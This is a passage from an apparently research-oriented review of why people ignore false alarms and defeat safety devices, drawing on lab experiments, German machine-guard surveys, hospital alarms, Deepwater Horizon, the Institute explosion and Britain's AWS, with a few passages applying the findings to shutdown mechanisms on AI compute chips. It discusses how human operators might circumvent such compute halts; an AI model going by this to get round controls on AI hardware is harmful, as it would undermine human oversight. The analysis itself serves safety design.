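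However, checking alarms takes time away from other work. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 19% fewer supply orders than similar students in the first experiment, who could not check. Raising the time for a check to about 14 seconds made little difference, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, three of the 12 students with the extra task ignored more than 90% of them, and the group as a whole ignored most of them. Operators who check alarms on a quiet shift may therefore ignore them during a busy start-up.

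Another remedy is the likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable a hazard is. Suppose a detector raises 100 identical alarms, of which 10 are true. An operator who matches probabilities, answering the same proportion of alarms as are true, will answer 10 at random and catch one real hazard on average. Now suppose the detector shows red for 12 strong readings, of which 8 are true, and amber for the other 88, of which 2 are true. If the operator matches probabilities for each colour, he will answer 8 red alarms and 2 amber ones, and catch about five real hazards with the same number of responses. Manzey and colleagues report that alarms of this kind improve decisions significantly when people have no other information. However, the amber alarm in this example is false 98% of the time, so people will soon stop answering it and miss the two real hazards it signals.

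Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people responded more appropriately to spoken alarms that seemed urgent, which reduced the cry-wolf effect. Designers can use urgent voices only sparingly, because an operator who hears one twenty times a day will probably get used to it.

The benefit of explaining false alarms is harder to judge. The students in the first chemical-plant experiment knew exactly how often their detector was wrong, and many ignored it anyway. The driving experiment suggests that people respond better when they can see why a warning occurred, but there the reason was visible on the road. A written notice after a false trip might not work as well.

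Manzey and colleagues recommend clearly instructing operators to respond to every alarm when they cannot check whether an alarm is real and missing a real one would be disastrous. Airlines usually apply this rule to cockpit collision-avoidance warnings.

### From ignored alarms to disabled devices

An operator can ignore a false alarm and keep working, but a false trip stops the machine before he can respond. To prevent the next one, he has to disable the device or get someone else to do so. The students in these experiments could not do this. Hospital staff can, and *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes cases in which staff found alarms so tiring that they deliberately disabled them.

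Because of this difference, the experiments could either overstate or understate how readily people bypass safety shutdowns. Disabling a safety device takes effort, may leave evidence and can end a career, so someone who ignores a red light in a laboratory might never disable a trip. On the other hand, false alarms did not cost the students £10,000 each, so they had less incentive to bypass the alarm. The students in the chemical-plant experiments worked for about an hour for a base payment of €7 and a bonus of at most €15, and the worst result of a missed fault was a smaller bonus. They also met real faults far more often than plant operators do. In the gauge experiment, half of all trials contained a failure, which regularly reminded students why the alert was there.

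The laboratory evidence is therefore a better guide to when people stop believing a device than to what they will do about it. For AI compute, it suggests that operators would be more likely to keep believing a halt if they could see its cause and check it against other data. A chip that stopped because its licence had expired could display that reason. If it stopped on a secret signal from a regulator, the engineers on duty would have nothing to check, like the students who had only a red light.

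## Surveys and field counts of bypassed machines and ignored alarms

Factory workers, unlike the students in the experiments, can switch off a safety device, and the fullest evidence on how they do it comes from Germany. Inspectors for the country's accident insurers had noticed serious injuries on machines whose guards someone had deliberately disabled. The official accident statistics had no code for this, so the insurers set up a study of metalworking firms, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, has since called it the only systematic study of the subject.

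### The German estimate of 37%

A full count would have meant inspecting about 133,000 firms, so the researchers used two questionnaires. The first asked people at training courses and the insurers' inspectors to estimate what share of the protective devices on machines were defeated. About two-thirds of the 940 who replied were inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that 14% of devices were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily, or 37% in total.

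The 37% is the sum of two average guesses, and nobody counted any devices. Later writers often treat it as a measurement. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, presents it as something the study had shown. The guesses varied widely. According to the annexes that DGUV publishes with the study, the standard deviation for temporary defeat was 20 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Inspectors put the total at 38% and company safety specialists at 32%. Inspectors may remember the worst factories they have visited, while specialists may prefer not to think badly of their own, so the true figure could be higher or lower than either estimate.

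The second questionnaire covered actual cases. Inspectors filled it in when they found a defeated device on a routine visit, or when employees openly told them about one, and returned 202 forms. Every form describes a defeat, so the forms cannot be used to estimate how common defeat is. They also overrepresent defeats that a visitor can see, such as a missing cover, compared with changes to software. Inspectors completed only about 31% of the forms on the spot and the rest afterwards.

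More than half of the machines on these forms dated from 1995 or later, so they were less than ten years old when the inspectors saw them in 2004. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, although the defeated guard was not necessarily the cause.

### Motives other than false trips

The first questionnaire also asked respondents to say in their own words why people defeat protective devices. The researchers sorted the 1,605 reasons into categories.

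| Reason | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or output | 226 | 14% |
| Ignorance or underestimation of the danger | 179 | 11% |
| Awkward design of the machine or guard | 177 | 11% |
| Making particular operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
| Simplifying the work | 122 | 8% |
| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

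The categories do not include false trips. Some may have been counted under saving time, but most of the defeated devices were of a kind that seldom trips falsely. Almost nine in ten were guards, either movable or fixed, and a fixed guard cannot trip at all. A movable guard usually has a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard, and that person generally knows why the machine has stopped. The stop is correct, since the blade or spindle is dangerous, but unwelcome to an operator who only wanted to look inside.

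The most common difficulty with the guards was seeing inside the machine. DGUV's full text of the study gives ratings of the guards' drawbacks from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Obstructing the view of the work scored 2.6, while restricting the machine's use, slowing the work and interrupting the process each scored about 2. The complaint about visibility was not always convincing. Operators often made it about machining centres, where opening the door does little to improve the view because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece.

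Some jobs cannot be done with the guard working. On certain computer-controlled lathes, an operator who wants to smooth a part with emery needs the spindle to turn faster than the set-up mode allows, so he defeats the guard and does it in automatic mode. The study's technical chapter reports that, of 100 machines on which people had defeated a device for automatic running, 60 had no safe way of doing the necessary manual work. For set-up and other special modes, the figure was 63 out of 82. The overview chapter gives a lower share, 30 to 40%, so the exact number is uncertain.

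People also bypass safety devices to clear faults faster. On average, 68 respondents estimated that clearing a fault without the bypass would take 59% longer, with answers ranging from no extra time to 600% longer. In 69% of cases, people did not restore the device for automatic running after the special job was over, although 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo.

Operators also rated the danger from the defeat lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, at an average of 2.5 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Company employees helped answer the operators' part of the form in 117 of the 202 cases, and in the other cases inspectors could enter what they thought the operator would say. However, the operators' risk ratings did not differ significantly between forms completed with and without employees, so the inspectors' guesses probably do not explain the gap.

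This means that operators of AI compute might have a reason to defeat a shutdown device even if it never halted a chip by mistake. Engineers who could not test or repair a server while its chip licence was being checked would be in much the same position as the lathe operator. They would need an approved way to do that work with some other protection in place, because reducing false halts would not help them.

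### Managers, manufacturers and later surveys

Firms usually knew when operators defeated a safety device. On the 202 forms, almost 60% of answers were that the firm tolerated the practice, and 14% were that it expected operators to do it. Four-fifths of operators thought the firm benefited. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown the customer how to defeat the device. The 60% figure comes only from firms where an inspector had already found a defeated device. Respondents to the general questionnaire, who were considering all firms, estimated that about a third tolerated the practice.

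In a later online survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, DGUV's research institute questioned 839 people, mostly safety professionals. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by DGUV in 2024, estimates that 27% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently and 17% temporarily. The 2006 figure of 37% was a share of devices in metalworking rather than of machines in all industries, so the lower figure does not show that defeat has declined. For wood and metal firms alone, the later estimate is 40%. More than half of the respondents nevertheless believed that defeat had become rarer over ten years, while about a fifth thought it had become more common.

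The reasons had changed little. Respondents most often linked defeat to troubleshooting and clearing faults (63%), followed by set-up and adjustment (52%) and repair (51%). Half said a superior had known of a defeat in their own firm or a firm they supervised, and only 17% could definitely say this had never happened.

The survey also found more defeat where managers tolerated it. Respondents in those firms estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. Of these respondents, 37% reported an accident caused by defeat, compared with 18% in other firms. The institute takes this as a sign of the managers' influence, which is plausible, but the same respondents reported on the managers' tolerance, the defeat and the accidents. A safety officer who has investigated an accident is more likely to have found out what the manager knew, and one who thinks poorly of his firm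 may rate it badly on every question. Small firms also reported more tolerance and more defeat than large ones, so firm size could explain some of the difference.

Estimates of the harm are even weaker. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a notice from a French body that monitors occupational risks in Europe, cites a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated devices. Respondents in the 2006 study blamed defeated devices for about a quarter of all machine accidents. The insurers recorded roughly 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents over four years in the late 1990s, so a quarter would be about 42,000 a year. The two figures come from different decades, and accident numbers may have fallen in between. Neither figure is based on a count of accidents that investigators traced to a defeated device.

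There are few comparable figures from outside Germany. The International Social Security Association (ISSA) writes that enquiries by German and Swiss insurers from 2011 found tampering to be very widespread, but the percentage it quotes is again the German 37%.

The insurers have tried to apply these findings before a machine reaches the factory. DGUV offers designers a checklist, *Incentive to bypass protective devices*. The designer goes through the tasks people will do on the machine, checks whether each is possible with the protection working, and considers what the operator would gain by defeating it. In the earlier lathe example, this would show that polishing needs a faster spindle than the set-up mode permits. The designer could then add a safe mode for polishing instead of fitting a switch that is harder to defeat. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, also blames most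 defeats on protection that does not suit the way people have to work.

### Hospital alarms

Hospitals have much better alarm counts than factories because their monitors can record every alarm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, collected all the alarms for 461 adults in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. Most of the roughly 2.56 million alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

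Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the patients' other readings and judged 89% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no action from the nurse. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The manufacturer had set the monitors to report atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, as a silent message, but the hospital had changed this to a beep. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation then became one of the main sources of excess alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding this alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops, so there would be less noise without anyone silencing a monitor.

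Other counts give very different shares of false alarms, partly because researchers define the term differently. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites a range of 86 to 99.5%, whereas *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count in which 15% were false and 71% were valid. A valid alarm may still need no response, for example when a patient's oxygen level does drop but recovers within seconds.

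Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed nurses at a children's hospital and classed each alarm by whether it was actionable, meaning that somebody needed to do something, rather than as "true" or "false". Almost none of the alarms on the ordinary ward were actionable, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015). Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when the patient had had more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

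This resembles the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory, but the nurses were not assigned at random to noisy and quiet patients. A busy shift could produce many alarms and also keep the nurse in another room. Bonafide and his colleagues acknowledged that their sample was too small to separate such influences statistically. They later filmed 551 hours of care involving 38 nurses and 100 children. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that nurses in this second study took more than ten minutes on average to respond and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. False alarms may have slowed the nurses, but Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times also varied with how long the nurse had already worked, how ill the patient was and how many patients each nurse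 had.

A nurse who responds to an alarm after ten minutes has still left the monitor on, but Drew and colleagues note that staff sometimes silence alarms from the central desk without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. They add that US authorities have warned of deaths after such silencing. Their study measured how many alarms there were and how many were false, but not how often staff silenced or disabled them.

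*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* examined how intensive care nurses responded to alarms. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47% after the nurses received a written guide. The study grouped deactivated alarms with silenced, delayed and ignored ones, so it does not show how many alarms the nurses switched off. More effective responses also do not necessarily mean that patients fared better. Deaths from missed alarms are rare, so a hospital would have to follow a great many patients to detect a change in the number of deaths.

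The evidence linking the number of alarms to nurses' fatigue is also weaker than hospital safety campaigns suggest. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey of 70 nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A survey this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

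### Tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm shares, meaning the share of warnings with no tornado. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share went with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

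The casualty figures do not show whether people had ignored the tornado warnings, so later researchers asked residents. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. People there who believed that false warnings were common were more likely to take shelter.

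In both studies, residents' beliefs about the false-alarm share had little relation to the actual share in their county. If people do not know how often their local warnings are wrong, a considered loss of trust is a less plausible explanation for the extra deaths. Residents might still react to a few memorable false alarms without knowing the rate, or areas with more false warnings might differ in some way the casualty study did not capture. A plant operator is better informed because he is present at every false trip.

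## Accident investigations on oil rigs and in chemical plants

Surveys can suggest how often people defeat safety devices, but they seldom show what happened as a result in a particular case. Accident investigators start from a single disaster and work out which devices were off, who had switched them off and why. A well-known example is the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, which killed 11 people.

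### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

Mike Williams was the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon and worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, which was drilling a well for BP. In July 2010 he told a federal panel that the general alarm, which warns everyone on board, had been set to "inhibited". Chris Baltimore of Reuters quoted him as saying that the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. According to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010), Williams testified that the system had been inhibited for a year and that he had complained about it repeatedly. He was suing Transocean at the time.

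Much of the alarm system still worked, although headlines reported that the alarm was off. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a main fire and gas panel on the bridge, with repeater panels in the engine control room and at the driller's workstation. In inhibited mode, the detectors kept measuring and the panel still indicated gas, but the sirens and lights for the rest of the crew did not start automatically. Someone at one of the three stations had to decide to sound the general alarm.

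In response to the testimony, Transocean said that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. It said a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm so that a minor local problem would not set it off. John Konrad, a mariner, also defended the practice. In *Critical Alarms* (2010), he argued that shipowners had wanted automatic responses so they could sail with very small crews, whereas the Deepwater Horizon had 126 people aboard, including two on watch on the bridge.

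In the forum thread *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, an anonymous poster who claimed to have worked on the rig until the previous December explained why the crew wanted the alarm inhibited. He wrote that false alarms would otherwise have woken everyone several times a day. Dust, summer heat in the engine rooms, steam from showers and burnt popcorn all set off the detectors, and one contractor pulled a manual fire alarm because he thought it started a washing pump. The poster said he had also worked on another Transocean vessel, the Deepwater Millennium, where the watchkeepers had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the whole crew heard it. False alarms were rare there, and there was usually no reason to inhibit anything.

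He also insisted that the emergency shutdowns, which could close fire doors and stop fans and some machinery, were separate from the general alarm and still worked. But the Coast Guard found that the system did not automatically stop the engines or close the ventilation dampers when it detected flammable gas. The poster's examples of automatic shutdowns involved smoke and hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, so the two accounts may describe different detectors.

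The poster wrote that the crew normally inhibited only the general alarm, but the Coast Guard reported that it was standard practice to inhibit certain individual detectors. According to the poster, an inhibited detector could still raise an alarm on the bridge but could no longer trigger a shutdown.

### The effect of the inhibited alarm

At about 21:50 on the night of the accident, the officer on watch felt the rig jolt. Gas alarms from the drill floor and the nearby shale shaker house, part of the system that handles drilling mud, appeared on the bridge panel. Someone on the drill floor telephoned her to report a "well control situation", and the first explosion followed immediately. Someone in the engine control room then rang to ask what was happening. She did not mention the gas alarms or advise the engineers to shut down the engines, because nobody had trained her to do so. A second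 explosion followed, and the rig lost its main power.

The bridge therefore had the warning, but people elsewhere did not. Williams testified that he had no warning of the blast. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports him as saying that a fully operational system would probably have sounded an alarm before it. The Coast Guard also found that the crew failed to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors activated, although their own procedure required it. It suggested that the presence of visiting BP and Transocean executives may have contributed.

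An automatic alarm might have given people a little time to move, but it is unclear whether that would have saved anyone. Investigators placed seven of the dead on or near the drill floor, where the drilling crew already knew about the blowout. The other four were in the mud pump room, where an earlier warning might have made more difference.

The inhibited alarm did not cause the blowout. Investigators from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, who wrote the second volume of the joint federal report, traced the blowout mainly to a failed cement barrier in the well. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, focused on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well. It concluded that the preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled inside it.

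Stopping the engines might have helped more than sounding the general alarm. Gas probably reached the engine rooms through their air intakes, and the Coast Guard judged that shutting the engines down immediately could have prevented or delayed the explosions there. The gas detectors in the intakes set off an alarm on the bridge but were not set to stop the engines, so an active general alarm would not have stopped them.

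Shutting down the engines was also dangerous, because they powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well. If the rig had drifted, it could have damaged the pipe connecting it to the well. Konrad gives the example of a false shutdown in a storm, which would leave a ship unable to steer into the waves. But he concedes that the blowout overwhelmed the watchkeepers and that an automatic system might have acted faster.

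### The bypassed panel in the drill shack

Williams also testified about the drill shack, the driller's cabin beside the well. It contained a control panel for the blowout preventer, with electrical parts that could ignite gas. A supply of fresh air kept the pressure inside the panel higher than outside, to keep gas out. If somebody opened the panel's doors and the pressure fell, the panel lost power, and the crew had to clear the fault and restart it.

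The crew had left the protection permanently bypassed to avoid these shutdowns. According to the Coast Guard, a colleague had told Williams that the panel had run this way for five years and that Transocean's other rigs did the same. If so, the practice had become normal well beyond one rig, an example of the normalisation of deviance discussed earlier.

The loss of pressure was real, but the trip was a nuisance in the sense that no gas was present. The trip also created a hazard, because a driller could not use a panel without power to close the well. A design that tolerated a briefly open door might have removed much of the motive for the bypass.

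Similar protection worked in the cabin next door. The mud logger, who monitored the drilling fluid, testified that he smelled gas and then lost his lights and monitors, which the cabin's protection was designed to shut off. Because the drill-shack panel was in bypass, gas could have entered it while the power stayed on. The Coast Guard could not establish whether this happened. It also considered the engines, electrical switchgear, corroded equipment, friction between moving parts and static electricity as possible ignition sources.

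### Bypassed interlocks at Institute

A bypass had clearer consequences at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, where a 4,500-gallon tank called the residue treater exploded during start-up on 28 August 2008, killing two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how operators had bypassed the interlocks that should have kept the tank safe.

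Operators disposed of waste containing methomyl, an insecticide, by feeding it slowly into hot solvent in the tank. At about 135°C, methomyl breaks down soon after it enters, so little builds up. In a cold tank it accumulates, and if the temperature then rises it can react all at once, producing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. Interlocks were therefore meant to keep the feed valve shut until the tank was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating.

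The heater had trouble reaching the required temperature. During earlier start-ups, some operators had bypassed the interlocks and opened the feed valve by hand when the tank was about five degrees too cold. Heat from the reaction then warmed it the rest of the way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) adds that managers knew about the practice.

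The interlock was tripping correctly, since the tank was too cold. But operators who had started it this way without harm probably saw the interlock as a problem caused by a weak heater. Like the lathe operators in the German study, they could not do the job as the equipment required. A better heater might have helped them, though a more reliable temperature sensor would not have.

In August 2008, the staff were restarting the unit after replacing the tank and installing a new control system. They skipped filling the tank with solvent and heating it, so it was far more than five degrees below its operating temperature. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about four in the morning, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty tank.

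The staff also believed that the waste contained little methomyl. They had found no crystals in the centrifuge that normally separated the product and concluded that the plant had not yet made any, but an incorrect solvent mixture had kept the methomyl dissolved. Laboratory samples taken upstream showed concentrations up to eight times the limit, but nobody reviewed the results. The waste entering the tank contained up to 40% methomyl, compared with the usual 22%.

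When the outside operator started the circulation pump that evening, the liquid was at 60 to 65°C. It soon began to heat up, and at about 22:25 a high-pressure alarm sounded. The alarm was genuine, but the control-room operator suspected a blocked vent, a less serious problem that had often raised the pressure in the old tank. Two men went to check. The tank exploded eight minutes later.

The causal link is strong here because an active temperature interlock would have kept the feed valve closed without anyone having to interpret a warning. The Chemical Safety Board named the bypass as a principal cause, along with missing equipment, poor training and an inadequate review before start-up. It also blamed pressure to resume production. Management had set no specific deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running down and many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week. The investigators could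 not determine whether fatigue had affected any particular decision.

Three years earlier, a hazard review team had assumed that the temperature interlock, which staff regularly bypassed, would work and that operators would follow the written procedure. The team therefore recommended no further protection against the tank bursting. It had covered 37 parts of the process in 12 meeting days of about six hours, or roughly two hours per part.

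The Chemical Safety Board is inconsistent about who could bypass the safety interlocks. It says a password protected them and control-room operators did not have it, but later blames a lack of password control for letting staff bypass them. The protection may have existed in the design but not been in force during the start-up, though the board does not explain the difference.

### Alarm floods after Milford Haven

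A safety system can also fail to protect a plant when nobody has switched anything off. On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously. According to HSE's 1997 report, a valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up in the process and eventually overloaded the flare system, which was meant to burn off gas.

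In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds. Real departures from normal running probably set off many of them, but the operators could not examine each one and work out what had caused the upset. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and it makes true alarms almost as hard to use as false ones.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, an industry body, published guidance on alarm systems in 1999. It suggested that an operator in steady conditions should receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the suggested maximum for a major upset.

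A plant could meet the target rate with six false alarms an hour, or by suppressing warnings that its operators need. The guidance therefore encourages engineers to remove alarms that require no action, combine those with a common cause and rank the rest by urgency. Engineers who follow it first decide which information the operator can do without, unlike someone who inhibits a whole alarm because it has become annoying.

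Other industries have also exceeded such rates. Konrad quotes a New York Times report that investigators partly blamed a fatal 2009 crash on the Washington subway on dispatchers who ignored alarms. According to the report, there were about 9,000 alarms a week, which is nearly one a minute, although several dispatchers presumably shared them.

### Controlling a bypass

Modern practice is to give each authorised bypass its own permit, time limit, substitute protection and record.

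The permit lists the device, the hazard it guards against and the reason for disabling it. Someone with authority, preferably not the person trying to keep production running, then decides whether to approve it. Staff at Institute would have had to mention the weak heater on a permit, and an approver could have asked why nobody had repaired it. The American standard for safety systems, which the Chemical Safety Board cites, also calls for key locks or passwords on bypass switches, so that staff cannot easily skip the permit.

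The permit sets a deadline for restoring the device, and any extension needs a new decision. Marsh's limits, described earlier, range from a shift to a few weeks. If the drill-shack panel was in bypass for five years, a monthly review would have required someone to renew the bypass about 60 times.

Before the bypass begins, the plant puts a compensating measure in place, such as a second instrument, a lower production rate or a person who watches the process and can stop it. The measure must be able to take effect before the hazard causes damage. On the Deepwater Horizon, the watchkeepers in effect replaced automatic action, but they had no clear procedure for stopping the engines. Konrad mentions a worse arrangement on another Transocean ship in 2008, where fire engulfed an engine room with its alarms inhibited and no engineer on watch.

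Everyone who depends on the device must be able to see that it is off. A control panel can show this with a light or a message, and the outgoing shift should tell the incoming one. A display alone may not be enough. When auditors working for BP visited the Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, the drill-shack panel showed faults and overrides that made its fire and gas detection system inoperable, but the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know. At Institute, the start-up went ahead even though the new control system showed the status of every safety interlock on a colour-coded display.

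When the work is finished, someone restores the device, tests it if necessary and closes the permit. An audit then compares the register with the actual switch positions and control system settings. It should also look for devices that staff bypass repeatedly, since these probably have a fault or a poor design, which another permit will not fix.

Evidence on how well plants follow these steps comes mostly from audits of single companies, often after an accident. At Institute, a 2007 self-assessment found that managers had not dealt with problems from earlier audits, and some of its own corrective actions were more than nine months overdue when the tank exploded. Such findings show how controls can fail, but not what proportion of plants follow them.

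After the accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer's hazard reviews examine the risk of intentional bypassing (*Accident*). A review team would have to ask operators whether they ever disable an interlock, then estimate the danger with it off. Operators are more likely to answer honestly if they expect the company to repair the heater rather than punish them.

### The limits of accident reports

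Accident investigators see the bypasses that come before disasters, but few of the many that cause no harm. Suppose 200 plants each bypass an interlock ten times a year, and one of those 2,000 bypasses leads to an explosion. Investigators will write a detailed report about that one, and someone who reads only such reports will find an explosion after every bypass, although the actual rate was 1 in 2,000.

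A bypass may also be so common that finding one after an accident is little evidence that it contributed. If Transocean's whole fleet did run with the drill-shack protection off, investigators would have found it off on any rig in the fleet that exploded, whatever the cause. To estimate how much the bypass raised the risk, they would have to compare rigs that had the protection off with similar rigs that kept it on, and accident inquiries rarely have such a comparison group.

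Physical evidence can partly make up for this. At Institute, the chemistry, the temperature records and the function of the interlock all support the same explanation. The Deepwater Horizon sank with its engines and most of its control equipment, so investigators depended more on witnesses. Williams was suing Transocean, which had its own liability to consider. These interests don't make their accounts false, but they do affect how much weight to give uncorroborated claims.

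The reports are more useful for understanding motives. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon inhibited the general alarm because of false alarms and bypassed the drill-shack panel because of unnecessary shutdowns. This is direct evidence that nuisance trips can lead people to disable protection, even where an explosion could kill them. At Institute, staff bypassed the interlock because a heater could not meet the condition it set. Three bypasses are too few to show how common either motive is, and accident reports do not cover plants that fixed a troublesome detector or heater before anyone bypassed a safeguard.

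## Britain's Automatic Warning System before and after Southall

British trains have carried the Automatic Warning System (AWS) since the 1950s. It sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches a signal that is not green, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Because trains have used the same device for so long, investigators have seen many drivers and several operators deal with it, whereas accident reports describe bypasses on one rig or in one plant. Some drivers have defeated it by cancelling the warning by reflex, without checking the signal. Others have isolated the equipment, usually after a fault or an unwanted brake application, so that it could no longer stop the train.

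### How AWS works

The system uses two magnets between the rails, a little under 200 metres before the signal. The first is a permanent magnet, and when a receiver under the train passes over it, the system prepares a warning. The second is an electromagnet that has power only when the signal is green. If the receiver detects it, a bell or chime sounds in the cab and the driver does not have to do anything. Otherwise, the driver hears a horn.

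The driver must press a button to acknowledge the horn. A visual indicator then stays on in the cab as a reminder (The Nightly, *Bedford train crash*, 2026). If the driver does not press the button quickly enough, the emergency brake comes on.

Drivers have little time to acknowledge a warning. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) gives the standards for one locomotive, whose driver had up to 2.7 seconds. If he missed that limit, the brakes stayed on until he acknowledged the warning and for at least 59 seconds afterwards. The railway's Rule Book also required him to stop the train at once and contact the signaller. A driver who presses the button a second too late may lose several minutes and delay the trains behind him.

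AWS follows the de-energise principle both on the track and in the cab. If the electromagnet loses power at a green signal, the driver hears the horn. On the locomotive that RAIB examined, the control unit applied the brakes by cutting the current to a valve, so a loss of current there would also stop the train. Some faults therefore produce false warnings and false stops.

The horn sounds the same for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to prepare to stop, as for a red one. It also sounds for some speed restrictions. Once the driver has pressed the button, AWS leaves the braking to him.

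### Reflex cancellation

John Uff, who led the public inquiry into the 1997 crash at Southall in west London, described the first kind of defeat in *The Southall Rail Accident Inquiry Report* (2000). Some drivers on suburban lines were cancelling AWS warnings for almost their whole shift. Trains on a busy line follow one another closely, so a driver may meet yellow signals for hours. If he passes a signal every two minutes for six hours and three-quarters of them are yellow, he will press the button 135 times, and most of those times he will already be driving at the right speed.

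These warnings are accurate, because the signal ahead really is yellow. Like the hospital alarms that were valid but needed no response, they would be just as frequent with more reliable equipment, in this case the magnets. Pressing a button is much simpler than reading a signal and deciding how hard to brake, so a driver can learn to press it without doing either. Driver vigilance devices, which require a regular sign of attention, have the same weakness. AWS still protects passengers if a driver collapses, because he will not press the button, but it does much less if he is awake and thinking about something else.

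Uff also reported that AWS was working in about 99% of cases in which trains passed a red signal. Someone could easily take this to mean that AWS does almost nothing. But the figure says little about effectiveness unless one also knows how much of the time trains ran with AWS working. If that share is w, the risk without AWS relative to the risk with it is:

(0.01 / (1 − w)) / (0.99 / w)

AWS was working in 99% of the cases where trains passed red signals, but that doesn't show whether it was effective. If it was also working for 99% of all running, trains passed red signals equally often with it and without it. If it was working for 99.9% of all running, trains without it were about ten times as likely to pass a red signal.

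Even the right value of w would not settle the matter. A driver who knows his AWS is off may watch the signals more carefully, which would make the system look less useful than it is. Some drivers also see a red signal in good time but misjudge their braking, and its warning horn cannot help them much.

According to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, trains passed 771 signals at danger in 1994/95 and 596 in 1999/2000, but fatal accidents from this cause happened less than once every two years. If Uff's 99% applied to 1999/2000, AWS would have been working in about 590 cases and not working in six. Because fatal accidents were so rare, nearly every driver who passed a red signal did so without killing anyone, and drivers would learn little about the danger from their own experience.

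### Southall

The second kind of defeat, isolation, preceded the Southall crash. On 18 September 1997 an AWS fault affected one of the two driving cabs on a high-speed train belonging to Great Western Trains. Maintenance staff could not trace the fault, and the train stayed in service. The horn in that cab would not cancel, so the brakes would not release, and a driver isolated AWS to get the train moving.

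Staff reported the problem, but the reports got lost before anyone acted on them. The train had a cab at each end, so turning it round would have put the faulty equipment at the back, but nobody arranged this. On 19 September the train left Swansea for London with the isolated cab in front.

At Southall, a signaller had set the route for a freight train of 20 empty wagons to cross the main line into a yard. An approaching passenger train therefore had caution signals and then a red signal ahead of it. Its driver missed two caution signals and was still travelling at 125 mph when he saw the red one. He braked, but the trains collided at more than 80 mph and seven people died.

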